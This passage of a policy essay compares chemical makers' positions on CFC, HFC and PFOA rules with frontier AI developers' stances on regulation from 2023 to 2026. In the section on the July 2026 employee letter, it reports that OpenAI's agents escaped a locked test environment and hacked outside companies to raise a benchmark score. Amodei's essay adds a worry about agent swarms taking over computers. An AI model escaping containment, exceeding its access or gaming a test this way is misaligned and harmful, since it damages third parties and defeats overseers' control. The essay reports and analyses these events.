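After the court's decision, California and several other states began writing their own HFC limits, so manufacturers faced different rules in different states. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act with support from Honeywell, Chemours, equipment makers and environmental groups. One of its two main sponsors in the Senate was a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell had an HFO plant. The act cuts HFC supply through tradable allowances, sets rules for leaks and reuse, and lets the EPA restrict HFCs in particular products.

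The allowances favor blends that contain HFOs, because the EPA weights each gas by its warming effect. R-410A, long the standard refrigerant for home air conditioners, scores about 2,088. R-454B, a blend of an HFC with HFO-1234yf, scores about 466, so the same allowances cover more than four times as many kilograms of it.

In 2023 the EPA set dates for moving new equipment to gases with lower warming effects. Chemours asked the agency to reconsider parts of this rule, and so did the Alliance in a joint petition with equipment makers and distributors, according to EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration of the Technology Transitions 2023 Final Rule*. Both had backed the act but evidently did not accept every deadline.

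The Trump administration proposed much wider changes in October 2025 and adopted most of them in May 2026. The final changes delay deadlines and loosen limits for supermarket systems, cold storage and other equipment (EPA, *Final Rule*, 2026). EPA argued that the old deadlines were raising prices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Some supermarket chains supported the change, but the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), which represents equipment manufacturers, opposed it. "This rule works against basic supply and demand," its president, Stephen Yurek, said in HPAC Engineering. The EPA had relaxed limits on the use of HFCs while the AIM Act kept cutting the supply. Suppose allowances permit 100 units a year, existing machines need 80 for repairs, and new supermarket systems would have taken 10. If the delay means new systems take 30 instead, buyers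 want 110 units and the price rises for everyone, including homeowners with an old air conditioner. The EPA and AHRI could both be right about prices, since supermarkets may pay less for equipment while everyone pays more for refrigerant.

In June, distributors and contractors sued over only the rule's supermarket and cold-storage provisions, according to PHCC (2026), a plumbing and cooling contractors' association that joined the suit. In July, NRDC (2026) asked a court to review the rule. The rule also ended a deadline for installing R-410A equipment, which eased worries about unsold stock, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*.

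In 1988 AHRI's predecessor hoped to avoid a CFC phaseout. By 2026 AHRI's members had redesigned their products and built factories around the new refrigerants, so a looser rule threatened the return on that investment. Chemours's interests are harder to determine because it sells both HFCs and HFOs, and while a shortage of HFCs raises their price, a delay slows HFO sales.

The next test may be a rule on HFOs. The refrigerant HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS, a large class of very persistent fluorine compounds, and the proposal was broad enough to cover HFO-1234yf. Honeywell and Chemours objected, much as DuPont had resisted limits on HCFCs around 1990.

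### PFOA, where DuPont stepped in as 3M left

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) also belongs to the PFAS class. It works like a soap, keeping the ingredients of Teflon and similar plastics mixed in water while the plastic forms. DuPont began buying it from 3M in 1951 and used it at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

Much of the evidence of harm stayed inside the companies. In 1981 3M told DuPont about eye defects in the offspring of rats exposed to PFOA. DuPont moved women away from work with the chemical and looked at the babies of exposed employees. By 1984 it had found PFOA in tap water near the plant. Managers discussed the problem that year and kept using the chemical. The public learned most of this from documents that came out after a local farmer, and later thousands of residents, sued.

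In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA and related chemicals, after finding one of them, PFOS, in the blood of people across the country. This was a warning to DuPont, which used PFOA to make Teflon, but it also created a supply problem. DuPont started making its own PFOA in North Carolina in 2002. One large producer's exit had led another to enter, which is the opposite of tipping. A CFC maker that quit alone in 1985 could also have expected another producer to take its place.

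DuPont changed course under legal pressure. In December 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA charges that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA. In January 2006 the EPA asked eight companies to cut PFOA emissions and product content by 95% by 2010 and to work toward eliminating both by 2015. DuPont joined, although its main replacement, sold as GenX, did not reach commercial use until about 2009. So it accepted a phaseout while still developing a substitute, as it had with CFCs. This program, though, was voluntary and carried no penalties. GenX was later found in drinking water in North Carolina.

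In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), the legal scholar Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales conclude from DuPont's internal documents that continuing to pollute was the profitable choice given what managers knew at the time, even though it eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. They argue that lawsuits, regulation and reputation all failed to deter DuPont, partly because it controlled most of the information. DuPont never had that control over information about CFCs, because outside scientists produced much of the evidence.

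| | CFCs (DuPont, 1986) | HFCs (Honeywell and DuPont, from about 2009) | PFOA (DuPont, 2000 to 2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of harm | Public, still disputed | Public, widely accepted | Largely private until lawsuits |
| Substitutes | Known compounds, unfinished | Patented and close to sale | Unfinished |
| Liability | Remote | Remote | Large and growing |
| Dependence on the product | About 2% of revenue | Moderate, with a successor to sell | Essential for making Teflon |
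| Position | Backed an unspecified global limit | Backed binding cuts | Expanded production, then joined a voluntary phaseout |

The table fits the idea that producers support binding rules when they have something else to sell, but it can't establish that idea because it compares four conditions across only three cases, and several of the conditions change together. PFOA differs from HFCs in who knew about the harm, how ready the substitute was, how large the lawsuits were and how much the company needed the product. Any of these could explain the difference in behavior.

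The cases also aren't independent. DuPont appears in all three, the Alliance lobbied on both CFCs and HFCs, and HFCs became a problem largely because they replaced CFCs. Managers who had watched the Montreal Protocol create a market for substitutes would naturally have seen that another rule could do the same. A fairer sample would include industries where the leading firm held a substitute and still fought regulation. The 2017 lawsuit is better evidence than the table because it allows a comparison of companies facing the same rule at the same time, but the comparison covers only four companies.

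### The ozone layer and the missing CFC-11

Support from producers matters less if someone can break the rule unnoticed. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and that somebody was making the chemical again, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

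The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. They could not locate the source of the rest, because few stations elsewhere were close enough to likely sources. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their recent average.

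The treaty's reporting system had missed the violation because it relies on what governments report about their own industries. Scientists caught it by measuring the air several years after it began. Big producers' support for the treaty didn't prevent the violation, since small foam companies could still save money by cheating.

The episode seems to have done little lasting damage. In their last full scientific assessment, from 2022, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and its UN partners expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment may already have changed these dates. Its executive summary has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

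The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the large 2026 hole to the weather, mainly an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. It estimates the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at the peak levels they reached around 2000.

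An exemption in the treaty poses a more serious threat. Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because negotiators expected almost none to escape. An April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* found that this use had grown by 163% since 2000 and that about 3.6% leaks out, compared with the 0.5% once assumed. At that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Carbon tetrachloride, one of these feedstocks, is used to make some HFOs.

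Governments still haven't closed the gaps in monitoring. When they met in Kigali in November 2026, measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and by-product of making HCFC-22, still didn't match what countries had reported. The Ozone Secretariat says governments encouraged one another to share emissions data voluntarily but could not agree on terms for new measuring stations, which are most needed in the Global South.

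## What leading AI developers have supported and opposed, 2023 to 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 the heads of several frontier developers have asked governments to regulate their companies, and some of those companies have lobbied against the bills that followed. A general call for regulation commits a company to little because it specifies no duties. Support for a particular bill is better evidence that a company would accept binding rules, since the company can read the duties it would take on. DuPont's 1986 statement was closer to a general call, because it backed a limit on CFCs without giving a number.

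### Altman's licensing proposal

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke the license of any company that broke its safety standards. OpenAI would have needed a license for its own strongest models. Altman also asked for independent audits and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that July and recommended a system of testing and auditing.

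Congress did not pass a licensing law, and OpenAI became less keen on the idea. In June 2023 Time published documents showing that the company had asked European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. His positions at the two hearings are partly consistent, because in 2023 he wanted licenses only for models above some high level of capability. But models became much more capable between the hearings, so a sincere supporter of licensing should have become more supportive of it.

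### Four rules with a text

Between 2024 and 2025, developers had to take positions on rules they could read.

| Rule | Outcome | What a large developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models it controls, pay for yearly outside audits, and face state lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed |
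| SB 53, California | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Governor signed it, December 2025 | Much the same as SB 53, but with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published July 2025, voluntary | Document its models, adopt a copyright policy, and assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models |

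California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In an August 2024 letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever their offices were. Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so leaving the matter to the federal government would in practice have left these models without such a rule.

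Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, objecting to a proposed state agency and to letting the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some whose employers were lobbying against the bill, signed a letter supporting it. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

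By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published their own safety plans. SB 1047 would have had less effect on the practices they described than on who could check them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as meeting state requirements if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic said it already did most of what the bill required, so the law would mainly bind competitors that did less. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting the bill, though its endorsement could still have helped it pass.

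New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than SB 53, with fines of up to $30 million. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized it as too broad and said the fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then spoke in favor of it while asking for a federal law.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is weak evidence of support, because the AI Act binds all these companies anyway and the code gives them an easier way to show that they comply.

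### Federal pre-emption and political spending

A federal law can pre-empt state laws, barring states from making or enforcing their own rules on the subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. If it had become law, SB 53 would have been unenforceable and no developer would have had to change anything. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

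Companies and their investors also began spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates). It favors a single national framework for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation isn't a formal OpenAI position. Meta set up its own super PACs, including one for California with $20 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

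These sums are better evidence of what donors want than most public statements, because donors have to spend money. But they show a donor's position less clearly than a letter about a bill does. A donor who wants "one national framework" may want a strong federal law or may only want to get rid of the state laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026, so donors had many proposals to support or oppose.

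### The July 2026 employee letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

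A week later, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

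The letter asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. OpenAI released a similar statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company said it believed that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools.

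No developer would have had to change anything if the government had agreed to the letter's request. The letter's main effect was probably to make more specific proposals respectable. Eight days later, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a list of possible domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argued that such rules would slow Chinese developers too, because the American models available to copy or steal would be less advanced.

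### Amodei's September call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable and just as badly behaved, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

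He had thought proposals to slow down in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

The plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and said it would do so whether or not other developers did.

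Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers train on, did not. The supporters had agreed to something fairly loose. Altman endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*), but this did not commit OpenAI to a bill.

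The government answered that the companies should do it themselves. David Sacks, who had shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told Amodei to "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe.

Sacks had a point, since no law stopped Anthropic from slowing down alone. But one company's slowdown would not slow the others. A CFC maker that stopped production alone in 1985 would have faced the same problem.

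### The November outline, item by item

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable."

| Proposed rule | What a developer would have to change | What Anthropic has done voluntarily |
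|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to the government or licensed testers, and accept that the government could block a release, a training run or internal use | Paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse |
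| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access an employee has | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Keep a much stronger new model out of research on future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back training or deployment at set capability levels until safety and security have improved to match | Delayed its next large training run from November to at least January |

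The power to block models would be the largest change. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that the government should use it only through a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary decisions. The power resembles the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, but it also explicitly covers models a company uses only internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but expects disputes over it because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

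The waiting period is the newest idea. Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the time lost depends on how much better the new one is at research. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a company would lose 30 days in a 60-day wait, because it could have done the same work in 30 days with the new model. If the new model would speed up research by only 10%, the company would lose between five and six days. The rule would therefore delay companies little while AI contributes little to AI research, and more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei wants it to matter.

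In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. If Anthropic kept up its own 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

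On pre-emption, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that following the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

The outline was more specific than any earlier proposal from the head of a frontier developer, but it was not a bill, and parts of it lacked numbers. Amodei did not say which capability levels would trigger the fifth rule. Reactions outside the company were cool, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November's elections, say AI regulation will be a priority when they take over in January 2027. But Steven Cohen of Columbia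 University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted frontier developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

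To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Averaging over many words gives the model's loss, and:

perplexity = e^loss

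A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though competitors can use them to judge how advanced its models are.

If the limits took effect, OpenAI would at some point have to stop improving its models' text prediction until it could show adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that exceeded it. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In the commentary *People must remain in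 control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a common measure would help anyone who later wanted to write a rule. But OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies, with no penalties, so the limits would not be binding.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. A developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its models in that stage, so the limit would push companies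 toward reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game.

Ivanov had estimated the size of this gap a few days earlier in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies under a cap would spend more of their money on reinforcement learning.

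By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the general aim and on sharing data, but disagreed about which measure to adopt. Anthropic wanted a law that provided for government testers and a power to block models, while OpenAI's proposal did not name a law.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to a December Axios report. The term means that an industry shapes the rules, or the agency that enforces them, to serve itself. In October, Sacks had made a narrower complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Sacks granted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies, but said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big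 Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

The complaint about the threshold is partly right. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and many startups could afford to train it. But a high threshold can also miss frontier models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. A bill could avoid both problems by adding a revenue test, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

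The charge of regulatory capture is harder to judge. Some of the rules would burden Anthropic less than its rivals, because it already has embedded evaluators and a short waiting period. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). These would hurt Chinese competitors and some developers of downloadable models. Critics have long suspected that Anthropic wants to ban such models. Anthropic declined to join other companies in a July 2026 letter defending downloadable models, but said in its own statement, quoted by Willison, that it had never advocated a ban.

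Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei argued against both. He also asked for the government to be able to stop Anthropic's own training runs. His September essay acknowledged earlier accusations of capture over Anthropic's support for regulation, and presented that support as part of the company's purpose. Neither the motive nor the accusation settles whether the rules are good, just as the bootleggers' profits in Yandle's theory didn't settle whether the Baptists were right to want Sunday closing laws.

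### The charge that Anthropic is racing

Other critics think Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and concluded that the industry should not police itself.

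On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The signers probably did not all want the same thing from the company.

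Amodei's essay twelve days later reads partly as an answer. He wrote that a "race to the top" meant showing that careful practices are possible, so that employees and customers would push other companies to copy them. He did not mean rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. He admitted that although being ahead gives a company more influence over others, it also speeds up the whole field. He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

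Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's example draws other companies into both a race toward safer practices and a race toward superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the best practices are still far from adequate. He added that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can also set an example, though a less influential one.

Anthropic's voluntary steps are the best evidence so far of what it will give up. According to Parekh, it moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more. Amodei considers a six-week delay to a training run significant because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and Lifland's model estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later as a result, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.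 Investors did not seem worried either, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. Anthropic describes the steps as experiments that it hopes to make more formal, but it can drop them unless a law requires them, as it dropped its commitments to pause.

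## Which of DuPont's conditions hold for AI developers

Most of the limits AI companies have offered so far are voluntary, and Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." A developer that wants limits to last needs a law that also binds its competitors. DuPont's history suggests seven conditions that could make a company want such a law.

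| Condition | DuPont in 1986 | A frontier developer in December 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of a harsher unilateral rule | EPA under a court deadline | President opposed to regulation, new Congress in January | Partly |
| A substitute to sell | Known compounds, unfinished | Safety methods that add to the product but don't replace it | Mostly fails |
| Low dependence on the product | About 2% of revenue | Nearly all revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, less at Google and Meta | Fails for the specialists |
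| A rule that also binds rivals | Treaty talks about to open | US-China talks, but no limits on training | Fails so far |
| Measurable harm and compliance | Ozone and factory output | Chips are countable, capability and danger much less so | Partly |
| Few producers, one dominant | About a dozen, one with a quarter of the market | Five to ten, none far ahead | Few, but none dominant |
| Exposure to liability | Remote | Real for direct harms, weak for diffuse ones | Partly |

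### Earlier comparisons with the Montreal Protocol

People have compared regulating AI with protecting the ozone layer for several years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed an international body to halt unchecked development of advanced AI, and cited the phaseout of CFCs as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and help for countries that would otherwise have lost out, and warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately. The treaty proposal in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* uses the protocol only to show that governments have done similar things before, and adds that this doesn't make an AI treaty easy.

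On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol on its anniversary. A commenter objected that the protocol had addressed "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because the industry was concentrated, there were very few plants and substitution was easy. The reply was that AI is concentrated too, since a handful of labs in one country have the frontier models.

The commenter is right about concentration, but the point about substitution relies partly on hindsight. In 1986 DuPont thought substitutes were five years away, and most of the patents came after the treaty. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who studied the ozone hole in Antarctica, calls it an "urban myth" that the companies had something ready to go. She says this in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a 2025 Your Undivided Attention podcast episode about lessons for AI.

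Solomon still thinks AI is a harder problem than ozone. CFCs made little money, so their makers didn't try very hard to keep them, while AI companies expect enormous profits. She also doubts that the public fears AI the way it feared skin cancer. So the protocol's defenders and critics mostly disagree about how easy the ozone problem was, and they agree more than they seem to about how AI differs.

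### The threat of a harsher rule at home

The Clean Air Act gave NRDC grounds to sue the EPA, which led to the court deadline that worried DuPont. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI, so no campaign group can get a court to set a federal agency a similar deadline for AI rules.

The White House has also made a federal rule less likely. In March 2026 it published a framework intended to prevent a "50-state patchwork", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the framework in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026). In September, after the heads of four developers had called for slower progress, President Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

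That fall the White House and some of the leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The accord gives the administration a reason not to regulate, which reduces the threat of regulation that moved DuPont.

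AI developers still face some threat of regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, states can still pass laws, and a serious accident could change many votes at once. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029. In September 1986 DuPont, by contrast, was at most fourteen months from the EPA's decision. An AI developer that opposes regulation today can reasonably expect to delay binding federal rules by two years, which is a long time in this industry.

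Whether a rule also binds foreign competitors depends on what it regulates. A California law on models sold in the state applies to Chinese models as well as American ones, but a rule about training or internal use reaches only developers within the government's jurisdiction. Amodei's proposed waiting period and the power to block training runs are rules of the second kind, so if only the United States adopted them, they would be fairly close to what DuPont most wanted to avoid.

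So fear of unilateral regulation is a poor explanation for Amodei's November outline. Amodei may believe the danger is great enough to accept the disadvantage. He may also expect export controls on chips to keep Chinese rivals behind, or expect the rules to cost Anthropic less than its American rivals. Readers can't tell from a public essay which of these matters most.

### What could count as a substitute

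HFC-134a could replace CFC-12 because it also worked as a refrigerant. The closest equivalent in AI would be a training method that produced equally capable models that people could reliably control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an ambitious version from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, then write a program that comes with a proof that it meets a safety requirement. A computer could check the proof even if no person understood the program.

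No developer sells a frontier model built this way. This research is closer to where DuPont's work on CFC substitutes stood in 1975 than in 1986. In 1986 DuPont could name the likely substitutes and list the remaining steps, and AI researchers can't yet do the equivalent of either with much confidence.

Testing and assurance are more developed, but they don't replace the original product. They are more like the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. Solomon recounts that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several pollutants by 90%, and that their executives came to Washington to say this was impossible. A General Motors engineer privately told a committee staff member that the company could build a clean car if Congress required it to. The carmakers missed the original deadline slightly and continued to sell cars.

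A rule of this kind would suit AI developers much better than a phaseout, and a developer with good testing methods could gain if the law required everyone to use them. Companies also have the most room to shape this kind of rule for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that technology companies have strong incentives to frame problems in ways that favor the rules they can most easily satisfy.

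Less risky AI systems are another possible substitute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research toward more capable general models while allowing safe narrow ones, which do one type of task. Narrow systems could do some valuable work, such as reading medical scans. But much of a frontier model's appeal is that one system can write software, read contracts and plan a project, so a company that could sell only narrow tools would lose most of that business.

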